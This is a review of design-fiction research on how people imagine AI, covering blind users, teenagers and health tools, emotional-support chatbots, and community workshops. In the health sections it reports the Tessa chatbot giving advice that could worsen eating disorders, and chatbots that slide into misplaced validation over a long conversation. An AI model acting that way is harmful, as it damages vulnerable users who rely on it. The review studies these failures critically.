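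The first author labelled passages in the transcripts, and the second author checked the labels against the interviews. After discussion they had 156 labels, which they grouped into five categories and 32 subcategories. A second reader who checks existing labels can catch mistakes, but is less likely to reach a different interpretation than someone who labels the transcripts from scratch. Cambre's three researchers, by contrast, had labelled most of their stories independently.

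### Careers and journeys

Participants imagined AI helping them cook, shop, exercise and order from touchscreen kiosks. One man wanted to be sure he was wearing suitable colours to a funeral. Some of this was already possible, since blind people could show a chatbot live video from their phones and ask about it. But participants had rarely considered or tried such uses, so part of their excitement was about existing technology.

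Going out alone mattered most to many participants. One man looked forward to no longer having to arrange times with a sighted guide. A woman liked the idea of deciding where to go based on how she felt that day. Six people imagined travelling abroad, and four imagined going to live concerts. A woman who was learning the ukulele wanted to visit Hawaii to explore the instrument's origins.

The jobs they imagined included doctor, counsellor, computer mechanic and drum teacher. One massage therapist said that, apart from massage, "I could never imagine what kind of job I might have". A man recalled that an American television drama had made him want, as a child, to be a prosecutor. Another had hoped to study singing until adults discouraged him because of his sight. One woman had a barista certificate but didn't work as a barista, because she would need a sighted person beside her.

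The interviewers asked directly about jobs and free movement, so how often careers and journeys came up is not very informative. The reasons people gave are better evidence. The barista certificate and the abandoned singing career existed before anyone heard a recording, which shows that some participants had wanted other work for years.

### Trust and dependence

Three participants were willing to give the AI all their personal information, whereas CANVAS's listeners had been much more guarded. One of the three wanted it to take care of everything, "like a family, someone who knows everything about you". But all three feared that relying on AI would weaken people's agency or let AI control them. The paper attributes one or both of these fears to seven of the 14 participants.

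People who already depend on technology may understand this combination better than others. One woman said she could not manage without apps that speak. A pastor worried that constant help from AI might become as hard to give up as a smartphone. He wanted to stay aware of his disability, because someone who forgets it could be helpless when the connection fails.

Three participants pointed out that even a small mistake in the street could be fatal. Others doubted themselves as well as the AI, since they sometimes had trouble remembering which way they were facing. These worries can't have come from the dialogues, where the AI never gives a wrong direction. The general fear of dependence is harder to trace, because participants had raised it in the first interviews and the team had written it into the script.

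### Different kinds of sight

Most participants had once seen colours and could picture the water lilies from the AI's description. *How Far I'll Go* reports that people blind from birth found colours largely meaningless and preferred to touch works of art. The paper cites two participants for this, but its table lists one of them as having lost his sight later. The reported difference may therefore depend on a single person, so designers should be careful about leaving out colours on this evidence. Chheda-Kothary (2026), writing about AI pictures for stories by blind and low-vision children, recommends emphasising the visual details that the children supply.

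Participants also complained that current AI describes a picture exhaustively from top to bottom, when someone with low vision may need only the parts they can't make out. One blind man said that AI should help people make the best use of the vision they have. Relying on partial sight can be dangerous, because a person may misjudge an obstacle they half see. One participant with low vision had resisted using a cane for a long time because they still had some sight.

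The interviewers asked everyone whether AI should treat different impairments differently, so it is unsurprising that people said yes. A dialogue could have tested how far the AI should go. For example, a tourist with low vision might walk towards a painting that looks interesting while the AI insists on starting from the left. Listeners would then have had to decide whether the AI was helping or getting in the way.

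### Stigma in a society that had supposedly overcome it

Everyone in the dialogues treats the blind character well, but one participant still expected strangers to make the remark she had heard when walking alone: "Why does a visually impaired person even come outside?" Even perfect directions to the museum would not spare her such comments. Another participant had seldom imagined any other occupation because so few jobs were available that it seemed better to "never let myself expect more".

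Some participants hoped that attitudes would change if sighted people saw blind people travelling alone with AI. Choi's team agrees and recommends making such use visible, but also argues that AI will have limited value without changes in employment and welfare. The interviewers partly prompted the subject by asking what social change was still needed. But the remark about coming outside was a memory that contradicted the fiction, so, like the objections to HawkEye, it is stronger evidence than agreement with the story would have been.

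### Whether the recordings changed anything

Basing the dialogues on participants' own interviews made them relevant, but it also meant that participants were hearing their own hopes repeated. Everyone had said they wanted to get around independently. The team then wrote a story about someone who does, and the listeners liked it. Their enthusiasm confirms that the researchers had understood them, but it isn't independent evidence that navigation matters most.

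The researchers could have learned more by comparing each person's two interviews. If the woman with the barista certificate mentioned it only after hearing about the policy planner, the recording probably helped, but if she had already talked about it on Zoom, the recording may have added little. At the end, the interviewer asked whether the dialogues had changed people's view of AI, but the paper doesn't report how many said yes. The researchers could also have written the dialogues from one group's interviews and played them to a different group.

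The mostly positive tone probably influenced the answers too. When Houde's team showed engineers a gloomy future, the engineers' conversation became gloomier, and hearing about a successful trip to Paris may have had the opposite effect. One listener wanted "this kind of technology" developed quickly, but she had just heard it work without a mistake. She might have been more cautious if the tourist had reached the monthly usage limit while crossing a street.

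The study also had no comparison group that did a second interview without hearing the recordings, so it can't separate the recordings' effect from that of the direct questions or of having had time to think. Choi's team acknowledges other limits. Its participants were older because of where it recruited them, their hopes reflected Korean society, and the two dialogues narrowed the futures they discussed. Neither dialogue focused on healthcare or family life, for instance.

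### Wanting more than a voice

The museum's AI can convey the painting only through speech. One man said hearing about a tree means little until he has run his hands over the ridges in its bark. The pastor suggested connecting the AI to a braille display, a device with pins that rise to form letters, so that he could check what it told him. Others wanted 3D-printed models, or a distinct vibration to warn them of stairs. Some would have enjoyed the painting more if they could have smelled what was in it.

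These criticisms concern an AI that communicates only by voice, and they would apply equally to a real assistant. They don't show that a recording is a poor way to study the subject, since people who had only listened to one on a laptop still suggested touch, smell and vibration.

Audio has different weaknesses. A recording of an assistant that warns of stairs by vibrating would need a buzzing sound or a character who mentions the buzz, so scriptwriters will tend to invent assistants that talk. Listeners can suggest a vibration but can't find out whether they would notice it on a busy street. They also can't glance back at an earlier line, so they could easily forget the usage limit by the time the planner's presentation succeeds. Chung and Liang, who made the storytelling game Once Upon a Future, learned from radio drama that spoken words are fleeting and that writing conveys details better.

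### Handling objects instead of hearing a story

*Imagining Artificial Intelligence Applications with People with Visual Disabilities using Tactile Ideation* (Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier project in which participants used touch to help them imagine AI. Six people took part in workshops in Cambridge, all of them heavy users of technology. Another eight took part in Bangalore, where they were learning computer and workplace skills through a charity, and only three of them owned smartphones.

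In Cambridge, each participant brought an object to represent a sixth sense they would like to have, and passed it around while describing it. Everyone then took someone else's sixth sense and a talking button that named a place, such as "at work". They imagined using the sense there and made a clay accessory for it. Finally, before anyone had mentioned AI, each group received an accessory from the other group and combined its sixth sense with a technology they already used.

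The two workshops produced 66 ideas. Four, such as knowing the future, had no particular connection with visual disability. Of the other 62, 40 involved other people. One participant wanted to know when they had offended someone who was hiding it. Another wanted to identify neighbours who claimed to have known them for 20 years but had never spoken to them. In Bangalore, people wanted to tell one-rupee from two-rupee coins at the temple, where asking for help would be embarrassing. They also wanted to know whether their relatives were pleased to see them.

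The six Cambridge participants then designed devices using craft materials and a set of AI components, including a person recogniser and a room mapper. All of them made tools for navigation or mapping. One admitted choosing maps because they were "more fun to make". The group had expressed quite different wishes an hour or two earlier, so the materials probably influenced what they designed.

The museum dialogue may have had a similar influence in Korea. Everyone had expressed an interest in navigation beforehand, so the dialogue didn't create it. But if the team had set a dialogue at a family dinner, with the AI whispering that an aunt looks bored, participants might have talked much more about reading other people's faces, which some of them did mention.

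Tactile methods also have practical problems. Objects gave people something to do with their hands while they thought, but some in Bangalore took them literally and treated a safety blanket as a parachute. Making models suited people with partial sight, but those with less sight were frustrated because they found it hard to arrange the pieces into a scene. Clay also made their hands sticky, a nuisance for anyone who explores things by touch. Morrison and colleagues left the craft boxes out of the Bangalore workshop because of the resistance in Cambridge. A recording requires no handling or model-making, and it gives all listeners the same story to start from.

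### Sound compared with text and video

Sound suits fictions about voice assistants because people would hear a real assistant too. In the museum dialogue, the AI stops talking while the tourist climbs the stairs, then says, "Great, you're at the top." Listeners have to wait through the silence, which readers would see only as the word "pause". Sound also allows a script to leave out the hardware, which a film would have to show. The dialogue never explains where the AI's camera is, so participants imagined smart glasses, canes and a robot with an arm to hold.

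Video can serve a similar purpose for sighted people. In *Anticipating User Needs* (2023), researchers showed programming teachers a two-minute film about a student with an advanced AI helper, then asked how such a tool could support learning. As with the Korean dialogues, the researchers did not present the same fiction to anyone in another form.

Researchers do not appear to have compared an audio fiction directly with the same story as text or video. Chung and Liang came closest within design fiction, but their recordings contained the players' stories and their photographs did not. Related experiments give mixed results. In *Refining Vision Videos* (2019), people read a short text about planned software, then watched a 20-second video with the same words spoken aloud. The videos prompted more additional questions and ideas than the researchers expected, and almost everyone recommended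 using both text and video. Some of the extra ideas may have come from people getting the description twice.

*Future You* (2025) compared text, voice and a talking avatar as ways to converse with an AI version of one's future self. Hope rose by 0.33 points with text and 0.37 with voice or the avatar, but after adjusting for starting scores, the researchers found no significant differences between conditions in hope, emotional state or motivation. *To Shelter or Not To Shelter* (2024), a virtual-reality experiment on tornado warnings, found a clearer advantage for audio. People responded less to text warnings as they got used to them, but this did not happen with audio. That advantage may not carry over to design fiction, which is meant to make people think and talk rather than act.

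A more engaging format isn't always better for research either. In *Big World, Little Me* (2026), people who watched a narrated video about height-related accessibility barriers reported much more engagement, empathy and willingness to offer support than people who read silent slides. The two formats also differed in movement and pacing, so narration may not explain the results. A fiction that increases sympathy could also increase enthusiasm for an imagined product, which would make the audience's approval harder to interpret.

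The Korean dialogues began as written scripts, so comparing the recordings with text would be fairly easy. Half the participants could hear the recordings while the others read the same lines in braille or with their own screen readers. Researchers could then check which group remembered the usage limit and which objected when the AI tried to replace the tourist's friend.

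## Scenarios of health and emotional-support AI, including ones that go wrong

The AI in the Korean museum dialogue never gave a wrong direction, and people who heard the dialogue mostly liked the future it described. Mistakes are harder to leave out of fiction about health, because an emotional-support chatbot can make someone's illness worse. Writers have to decide whether to show the chatbot working, failing or both.

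In *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) described four health tools to teenagers and let them work out what could go wrong. *Fictional Failures and Real-World Lessons* (Kollig, Pater, Nova and Fiesler, 2025) uses design fiction about failure to examine the ethics of emotional-support chatbots. In *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) asked participants for hopeful stories about AI, but the participants kept writing about AI that broke down.

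### Four health tools in two versions

Lee's team chose its tools by searching the literature and consulting two of its members, professors of internal medicine and pediatrics. Doctors would use two of the tools, and teenagers would use the other two themselves. Each tool had a version close to existing products and a more advanced one.

| Tool | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| ScribeBot | Transcribes and summarises a patient's conversation with the doctor | Also films the patient's face and body and analyses the recording |
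| HealthRisk AI | Calculates a patient's risk of an illness from a large set of other patients' records | Recommends medicines and prescribes them without a doctor's approval |
| Wellbeing AI | Tracks everyday health data and gives personal recommendations | Also reads emotions from the face, and alerts the doctor if it predicts a serious problem |
| MedHealthGPT | Chats about symptoms, suggests possible conditions and offers emotional support | Acts as a therapist with "human-like emotional intelligence" and diagnoses mental illness |

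The researchers interviewed 16 teenagers aged 13 to 17 (average age 16) between June and August 2024. Fourteen were girls. Most came from two summer programmes in the western United States for high school students interested in healthcare careers, so they may have been more comfortable with doctors than other teenagers are. None mentioned having a severe health condition, and a teenager who sees a specialist every month might have answered very differently.

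Each interview took an hour over Zoom. After some general questions about health and AI, the interviewer shared a slide with a picture of one tool and a few sentences about it. The teenager gave a first impression, then discussed advantages and concerns. The interviewer then introduced the advanced features and asked about those. The team varied the order of the tools. They also told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, because young people may be especially inclined to say what an adult wants to hear.

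### What the teenagers supplied themselves

The published descriptions set out what each tool can do, but none shows a tool making a mistake. The teenagers had to think of mistakes themselves, and they often drew on products they knew. One pointed out that a Fitbit or Apple Watch sometimes miscounts steps, though this was "not really that big of a deal". Another, who had searched Google about a headache and found alarming illnesses, expected MedHealthGPT to exaggerate too. Teenagers who used chatbots and search engines more often tended to trust the health tools less, because they had seen more wrong answers. They were judging by the ChatGPT of 2024, and teenagers who have grown up with better models might answer differently.

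Trust also depended on the illness. HealthRisk AI's score came from 30,000 patient records, and several participants found this number reassuring. One would trust the score for a cold or flu but not for a rare disease, reasonably assuming that the records would contain few cases. They trusted predictions about mental health less than predictions about physical health, since people cope with stress differently. One participant thought the system would need data on a patient's neighbourhood, family life, work and income.

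Participants saw the tools partly as a way to learn. Many had a family history of conditions such as heart trouble or high cholesterol, and wanted to know their own risk so they could address it with their doctor. Wellbeing AI might help teenagers form good habits early. But one participant worried about becoming dependent on its recommendations, because "you wouldn't really know what to do if you didn't have the health tracker".

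The descriptions didn't say who could read the information the tools collected, and the teenagers imagined different readers. Some thought of companies or hackers, as adults do. One imagined telling a doctor about a mental health problem, which ScribeBot would write down and the doctor would then tell the teenager's parent. Lee and colleagues treat this fear of parents finding out as specific to the age group. It is plausible that many teenagers share it, although the paper quotes only one who does.

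MedHealthGPT raised the opposite hope. One participant thought teenagers struggling with addiction might talk to it because they wouldn't have to admit anything to a parent or counsellor. But a chatbot keeps a written record, which a parent might find more easily than a doctor's notes. Nobody in the published interviews mentions this risk, and the scenario gave them no reason to. A story in which a mother picks up her son's unlocked phone would have raised it.

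### Why the advanced versions did worse

Most participants liked the first versions and were more negative about the later ones. One called filming a doctor's visit "a strict no", and others found it invasive for Wellbeing AI to read their emotions. However, most welcomed the alert to the doctor. One participant had volunteered in a hospital and interviewed patients who had ignored symptoms of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, until they were very ill.

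This doesn't mean that teenagers dislike more advanced AI in general. The later versions added cameras and removed doctors, and people might object to either at any level of technology. The teenagers also always saw the later version second, after spending several minutes thinking about concerns. They wanted a doctor to check HealthRisk AI's prescriptions, but the description said it would prescribe medicine "without doctor's approval", and mentioning a missing safeguard is likely to make people ask for it.

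Their objections to the camera and the virtual therapist are more informative, because both were described favorably. The camera would potentially give "better analysis and insights about the patient", but most participants were uneasy about it or thought it unnecessary. MedHealthGPT was described as having humanlike emotional intelligence, yet participants said it would lack a human therapist's personal connection and experience. They may not have believed the description, or they may have meant that even a perfectly sensitive machine could not replace a person. Designers would draw different conclusions from these two objections, and an interviewer could tell them apart by asking, "Suppose it understood you as well as your best friend does. Would you still want a person?"

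### Starting with a failure

Such descriptions can miss problems like those of Tessa, a real chatbot that supported people with eating disorders. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), professors developed it, the US National Institute of Mental Health funded it, and the National Eating Disorders Association launched it. In March 2023 the association announced that Tessa would replace a telephone helpline that answered 70,000 calls a year. Users soon found that it gave advice that could make their disorders worse, including diets for losing more weight and vigorous exercise programmes. *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025) notes that Tessa had been in use for more than a year by the time the association faced criticism.

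Tessa would have sounded excellent if described in the style of Lee's slides. It was always available, experts had designed it, and it gave personal advice about healthy living. A diet tip isn't obviously a mistake either, since many people could read it without harm, but it is dangerous to a reader with anorexia. A fiction can show this kind of failure only if it includes the person who receives the advice.

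Starting the story after the failure also changes what readers have to think about. A story might open with a woman who has followed a chatbot's diet for two weeks and feels faint. Her sister finds the conversation and looks for a number to call, but the helpline has closed. The question for readers shifts from whether they like the chatbot to who should have noticed the problem, whether the company should contact everyone who received the same advice, and whether the helpline should have been closed before anyone knew its replacement was safe. Some of the remedies, such as keeping human staff on the phones, don't involve better software.

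A story can easily show one bad reply, but emotional-support chatbots can also fail gradually. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) points out that most earlier research examined single replies, broad categories of risk or effects on users, and neglected how emotional and ethical tensions build up over a conversation. It lists crossed boundaries, misplaced validation and breaches of confidentiality among the problems that other researchers have documented. Misplaced validation might begin with a chatbot agreeing that a user's friend was thoughtless. Twenty messages later, it might agree that all the user's friends are against them, though no reply looks much worse than the one before.

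Fiction suits this problem well because a writer can show the first message and the twentieth and skip the rest. But a reader who sees only those two messages will notice the change at once, while the person in the conversation might not. Participants who say they would have stopped using the chatbot are therefore judging a much clearer warning than they would get in real life.

Designers can also write scenarios in which their own systems fail. *Adaptive LLM Agents* (2025) treats its proposed mental health companion as a diegetic prototype and places it in imagined near-future settings. The scenarios explore risks and opportunities for people who have symptoms of depression and anxiety but no diagnosis, and often no access to professional care. Designers are well placed to know how their system could fail, but they also have a reason to choose problems that a better design would fix. Someone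 else may have to write scenarios about whether such a companion should exist at all.

The choice of character also affects what readers compare the AI with. Lee's teenagers mostly compared MedHealthGPT with a doctor or therapist and judged it worse. The people in *Adaptive LLM Agents* often have nobody to compare the AI with. A fictional chatbot that gives mediocre support looks like a poor substitute if the character has a good therapist, but the same conversation may look valuable if the character would otherwise spend the night alone. Some of Lee's participants made this argument on behalf of others, such as people who "don't want to talk to real people".

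### Breakdowns in hopeful stories

Basoah's team left it to participants to imagine how AI might fail. The team divided 10 Black Americans, all of whom had used AI tools before, between two workshops and asked what stories would emerge if participants approached AI with hope. The team defined hope as imagining futures they would like while taking injustice and hardship seriously.

The participants wrote the stories together, using a procedure the researchers call Exquisite Tellings. It adapts Exquisite Corpse, a game played by Surrealist artists, in which one person draws a head, another a body and a third the legs, without seeing the whole figure. In the workshops, each story had three parts, written by three people who could see only selected portions of each other's writing.

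In an invented example, one writer introduces Denise, whose assistant tells her when to eat, which bus to take and when to ring her mother. The next writer learns only that Denise depends on an assistant, and has it go silent during a storm. The last writer, who knows about the storm but not about the bus or the mother, has Denise knock on a neighbour's door, and the two work out which people on the street need help. No single writer planned a story about neighbours or had to defend a complete vision of the future.

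The stories repeatedly included faulty algorithms and mechanical malfunctions. When the AI failed, the main characters had to face how much they relied on it and look for solutions without technology, and they rediscovered their own strengths. Basoah and colleagues call this "hopeful failure". They conclude that participants were cautiously optimistic about AI, seeing it as useful but fallible, and wanted people to keep control over their own lives.

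A story's need for trouble doesn't seem enough to explain the breakdowns, because the voice-assistant stories that Cambre's team collected had plenty of trouble and the assistant seldom malfunctioned. The request for hope probably contributed. A writer who wants a character to end the story stronger has to give that character something to do, and an assistant that handles everything leaves very little. If the assistant breaks in the second part, the character can act in the third. The 2026 participants may also have seen more AI errors in their own lives. With so few participants, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

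The researchers had asked for hope, not failure, so the breakdowns are better evidence of what participants thought than the happy recoveries are. The recoveries still show what people valued enough to want back. Someone who has Denise rediscover her neighbours probably worries that assistants could make neighbours less important, which is much more specific than a general fear of dependence.

The researchers also influenced the result. The first author, a Black American scholar, was the only team member who met the participants, and wanted the sessions to feel more like a campfire than a laboratory. This probably helped people to write openly and spared them from explaining cultural references. The first author also felt like a co-creator of the stories and recognised personal hopes in them, which makes a hopeful reading more likely. The rest of the team discussed where their interpretations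 differed.

A story about AI failing is hopeful only if the character has something to fall back on. Denise has a neighbour, and she could presumably find a bus before she had an assistant. The pastor in the Korean study feared that a blind person who grew dependent on AI could be helpless if the connection failed. Tessa's users would have lost their helpline as well. Stories of recovery can reveal abilities that people want to protect, but they may also make a breakdown seem safer than it would be for someone who never had those abilities or has lost them.

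### Keeping the tone from deciding the answers

A bleak fiction can lead to bleak answers simply because it gives participants an example of what could go wrong. If they have just read about a chatbot whose diet advice starves a patient, dangerous advice is the first risk they will think of when asked. They may also assume that the researchers disapprove of chatbots and want to hear criticism. Houde's gloomy ending seems to have darkened the engineers' mood, but an ending can also change what people discuss. Participants who are condemning bad diet advice have less time to wonder who reads the conversations, even though that might affect many more users.

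A cheerful fiction has the opposite problem, and a bare list of features tends to be cheerful because it describes only what the technology does when it works. Lee's interviewers partly made up for this by asking about concerns after asking about advantages. Their prompts about sensitive topics such as sexual health and drug use also brought out discomfort that the idea of a general checkup had not, so it is hard to tell how worried the teenagers would have been without the prompts.

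Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024), in *On manipulation by emotional AI*, tried to keep their fictions balanced from the beginning. They studied what British adults think of AI that reads and reacts to emotions, for example from a face, a voice or social media posts. In ten focus groups, 46 people discussed how it might work in everyday settings including homes, transport, workplaces, toys and social media. The researchers used neutral wording and had participants make a choice, then used ContraVision, which presents positive and negative versions of the same technology.

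This order is useful because participants commit to a response before anyone suggests that the technology is good or bad. If someone lets a toy read their child's emotions but changes their mind after seeing the negative version, the researchers learn both their first opinion and what changed it. If the negative version came first, the researchers would learn only the second opinion.

The focus groups worried about manipulation mainly when discussing social media, where they mentioned deepfakes, false information and conspiracy theories, and "emotoys", which respond to a child's face and words. This suggests that people were thinking about the particular situation, especially whether the user could recognise and resist the influence. If the fictions had just made everyone suspicious, the same worry should have been as prominent in discussions of cars and offices.

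Bakir and colleagues then surveyed 2,068 people, chosen to match the make-up of the UK population. The survey presented positive and negative statements about ten uses of emotional AI. Large majorities were concerned about manipulation through social media and emotoys. Asking about manipulation always introduces the idea, but the researchers asked because people in the focus groups had raised it repeatedly. The survey can also estimate how common the concern is.

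Giving people one good version and one bad version can still be unfair if the stakes differ. Suppose that in the good version MedHealthGPT correctly tells a boy that his headache comes from skipping lunch, and in the bad version it misses a brain tumour. Most people will remember the tumour. The versions are easier to compare if the boy has a tumour in both, and the chatbot either sends him to hospital or tells him to eat something.

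Even a well-matched pair of stories doesn't show how often the chatbot fails. Someone who reads one success and one failure might think it is wrong half the time, when the real figure could be one in ten or one in a million. Researchers could state a rate in the fiction, or show the tumour case among dozens of ordinary conversations, as HawkEye's participants received Annie's news one day at a time. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, is more concerned with which harms people can foresee, for which a single vivid failure may be enough. But people who are asked whether they would use the chatbot need to know what they would be risking and what they would do without it.

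## Who does the imagining: designers, citizens and people left out of design

The concerns that a design fiction brings out depend on who takes part. In Lee's health study, a teenager feared that a parent would learn of a mental health problem through ScribeBot, a risk that adults might overlook. In several studies, the participants design or research technology professionally, and critics have long complained that speculative design treats such people's worries as everyone's. Some researchers have responded by inviting people designers rarely consult.

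### Letters to people who study robots

In *Letters from the Future*, Luria and Candy (2022) posted three letters from imagined futures to 15 researchers who work on social agents (robots and software that interact with people socially). Luria and Candy wanted people in the field to discuss ethical problems while they were still deciding what to build.

Ethnographic Experiential Futures is a method for turning futures that people already have in mind into things that others can encounter. In the first step, Map, researchers ask people which futures they expect, want or fear. Luria and Candy interviewed three experts for 30 to 45 minutes each: an academic at a robotics institution, a designer who exhibits robots, and an artist who works with AI. One interview produced the idea of an agent that helps with learning, adapts to each person and tracks their achievements.

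An optional step, Multiply, adds alternatives that challenge what people said. The experts had mostly described futures they hoped for, so Luria and Candy added complications of their own. In the next step, Mediate, researchers turn the ideas into something tangible. Luria and Candy worked out each agent's indirect effects on society, listed everyday paper objects such as notices and notebooks, and looked for combinations that told a story. In Mount, researchers stage the encounter, which Luria and Candy did by post because of the pandemic. Researchers then Map again, this time recording how people respond.

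The ideas about learning became a letter from Gates Middle School, dated 2031. It contains a tutoring agent's report on the recipient's child, who is called Briar Joni and has the recipient's surname, and a note in which the principal complains that the child tried to cheat the algorithm of the agent, Tutori. In the second letter, dated 2034, a company called Veritas tells recipients how well they have lived up to their own values that year and encloses a form for updating them. In the third, known as the Blackout letter and dated 2039, an underground group offers an agent that protects the home from surveillance, much like a guard dog, and that nobody fully controls. The group writes on paper to avoid tracking.

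Eight of the 15 participants were PhD students and three were professors. The participants received the letters in random order and answered 13 questions online after each one.

### Where the researchers disagreed

Some participants saw little connection between the letters and robotics, while others thought privacy and data were central to their work. Luria and Candy suspect that the paper format caused part of this disagreement, since a letter contains no robot. Participants also disagreed about whether agents should assess people's social lives. One found collecting such data at home alarming but essential for an agent to adapt to its user. Another wanted researchers to use as little data as possible. Some trusted the field to examine its own ethics, while others wanted the law to limit what people can build.

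The school letter drew people in most easily. One participant without children felt proud of Briar Joni, whom the school had accused of manipulating the software. The Veritas letter was harder to accept because it described a choice the recipient had supposedly made, and one person was "a little confused about why I had signed up". Luria and Candy conclude that people respond best to a story about someone close to them, set in the near future. The school letter had both features and a familiar setting, so we can't tell from it which of the three mattered.

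Luria and Candy admit that the answers were rather predictable. They could not ask survey participants what they meant, and participants never compared the letters or discussed them with each other. The three subjects were also so different that the letters would have been hard to compare. Luria and Candy recommend interviews or group discussions, and suggest that people could reply with their own letters.

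The choice of participants may be another reason, since people who research social agents have probably heard the arguments about data and regulation many times. A parent who opened the school letter might have asked whether Briar Joni could appeal, and a child might have explained how to cheat Tutori.

### Designers decide what an AI agent may do

Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, asked designers about AI in their own jobs. Their fiction, "What could Idy do?", is told on 21 cards and follows a team making an app for hikers on a platform with an AI agent called Idy. On one card, Sandra can't find a photo she took of a hiking map, and on another, Dave keeps returning to the same image. Most cards have a question on the back, and some also have a flap that hides the researchers' own solution. Participants gave their answer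 before opening the flap and criticising the researchers' solution. Houde's team used the same order with its engineers.

Ten people with full-time jobs in the United Kingdom took part in individual sessions of about 54 minutes. The paper calls them professional designers, although seven had research jobs, one managed communications projects, and two had "designer" in their job title. Eight of the ten had a positive attitude towards AI.

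Participants were happy for an agent to write up meetings, organise image collections and remember what a designer had been looking at. They also wanted it to offer counter-examples and rough ideas to build on. One participant suggested that it should deliberately misfile some pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues see this as a way to stop designers relying on AI too much, but the participant was talking about finding inspiration in unexpected combinations.

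Some participants, however, had reservations about Idy's role in creative decisions. On one card, Sandra says an idea aloud while making breakfast, and Idy turns it into images before her meeting. One participant objected that he would want to be in control at that stage. Another said she would welcome surprising suggestions while exploring, but not when she was under pressure and already had a plan.

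Several participants also wanted to keep the agent away from clients. In the story, a client called Steve brings his own pictures and generates more with text prompts. Participants proposed giving someone like Steve a separate view where he could comment but not edit, though one would have let him tell Idy what app he wanted. The study is good evidence of what designers would accept, but designers have an interest in who can use the tool. Clients might have welcomed the chance to try out ideas without waiting for a designer.

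### Agents made by citizens and judged by experts

*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops with members of the public, one with eight people and the other with six. Participants included priests, students, journalists and retirees. After a short introduction to AI, they completed stories in which they wake to find that something extraordinary or awful has happened with an AI agent. They then built agents from materials such as Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, and described how each might help or harm a community.

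The two workshops produced 14 agents. At a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, non-profit organisations and AI research assessed them in five groups. They placed the agents on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, judged whether the agents would work, and discussed what government and industry would need to provide.

The paper is about how to run such workshops, and doesn't describe the agents or the experts' verdicts on them. One lesson is that participants should stay involved for longer. Each workshop had new participants, so the people who invented the agents weren't there when the experts discussed them. The experts could explain why an agent would be hard to build, but its inventors couldn't respond or argue about whether a community would want it.

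Without an introduction to AI, a retiree and a law student might have meant different things by "agent". But computer scientists chose the examples in the introduction, which could also have influenced what people imagined. Schneiders and colleagues ask whether they are really objective and answer, "No. Of course not." They recommend that researchers examine their own biases, which is sensible but hard for anyone else to check. Giving two groups introductions with different examples would show how much the examples mattered.

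### The complaint about comfortable Western futures

Prado de O. Martins and Vieira de Oliveira (2015) argued in *Futuristic Gizmos, Conservative Ideals* that speculative and critical design was made "by, for and through the eyes of" the Western intellectual middle classes. One of their examples is *Republic of Salivation*, Michael Burton and Michiko Nitta's project about a grim future in which the government feeds citizens rationed meals. Prado de O. Martins and Vieira de Oliveira point out that people in many countries already live this way. The project works as a warning about the future only for an audience that has never depended on rations.

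The essay finds the same narrowness in the pictures. It says that in most projects people of colour hardly ever appear, couples are heterosexual, poverty happens somewhere else, and characters cope with catastrophe by buying elegant gadgets. This is an impression of the field, because the essay does not count projects, but it names specific works that readers can check. It criticises designers for studying science much more carefully than society and for showing their work mainly in galleries. It argues that they should learn from feminist and queer theory, take their work to a wider public, and accept responsibility for its politics.

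A Parede reports in *Cheat Sheet for a Non- (or Less-) Colonialist Speculative Design* that some designers thought the criticism greatly exaggerated the problem, while others wanted to discuss it. The speculative designers Dunne and Raby had already written, "The days of designers dreaming on behalf of everyone have passed."

Farias, Bendor and van Eekelen (2022), in *Social dreaming together*, suggest that this announcement may have been premature. They examined 66 speculative design projects from 2003 to 2021 that claimed to involve people who weren't designers. Fifty-one had taken place since 2015, which suggests that many designers had taken up the idea. But 55 of the 66 were in Europe or North America. The English search terms would have missed some work elsewhere, so the true imbalance may be smaller.

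### A utopia from Chicago's South Side

In the summer of 2020, Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt invited young people in a paid design apprenticeship on Chicago's South Side to imagine the future of their city. Harrington and Dillahunt (2021) explain in *Eliciting Tech Futures Among Black Young Adults* that people from such neighbourhoods seldom appear in speculative design, either as authors or as characters. Six people joined, five of them young Black women, and the average age was 17.6. One participant left after the third session.

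The group met on Zoom for six sessions of about two hours and used a printed workbook the researchers had mailed to them. The first session introduced speculative design and Afrofuturism, which imagines futures from the position of Black people. The researchers also showed three short clips from *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology with terrible consequences. In later sessions, participants described good and bad futures for Chicago, invented technologies and wrote stories about them, partly by building on each other's ideas.

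Participants recognised their own surroundings in the clips. One clip, in which people rate everyone they meet, reminded Erica of former prisoners who can never get ahead because of their record. Another shows an implant that replays a person's memories. The episode is about a jealous husband, but Kendall thought of the authorities: "They would find ways to use that against us." Others in the group suggested that "they" might be police or teachers.

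Their utopias were more modest than designers' utopias usually are. Brandon imagined a city with no police brutality because it had no need for police. Erica, who had noticed that home prices fell as one moved south or west, wanted affordable homes. Harrington and Dillahunt observe that such utopias describe what other groups already have. *Republic of Salivation*, by contrast, presented conditions already familiar to many people as a future nightmare.

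Their inventions were more fantastic. Erica and Ashley wrote about magnetic rings that clean the ocean and feed homeless people in 2050. In Ayanna's story, Dr Riley builds magnets into a pavement to draw a deadly virus out of anyone who walks over it. Neighbouring towns laugh at her and refuse to copy the pavement, so only her town is cured. Brandon's character wears virtual-reality glasses to have dinner with friends during permanent social distancing. He discovers that his words can cure people and restore buildings, and by the end he no longer needs the glasses.

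Harrington and Dillahunt conclude that all the technological futures contained some form of racism, and ask how people who have never lived without racism could imagine technology without it. The discussions support this conclusion better than these stories do, since the stories are about disease, pollution, homelessness and isolation, and don't mention race directly. Participants were also working during a pandemic and protests against police violence, and had listed what was wrong with Chicago before they began inventing. Wealthier teenagers on the city's North Side might also have written about curing a virus that summer. Without such a group for comparison, the study can't separate the effects of racism on people's imagination from the effects of that year's events and the exercises.

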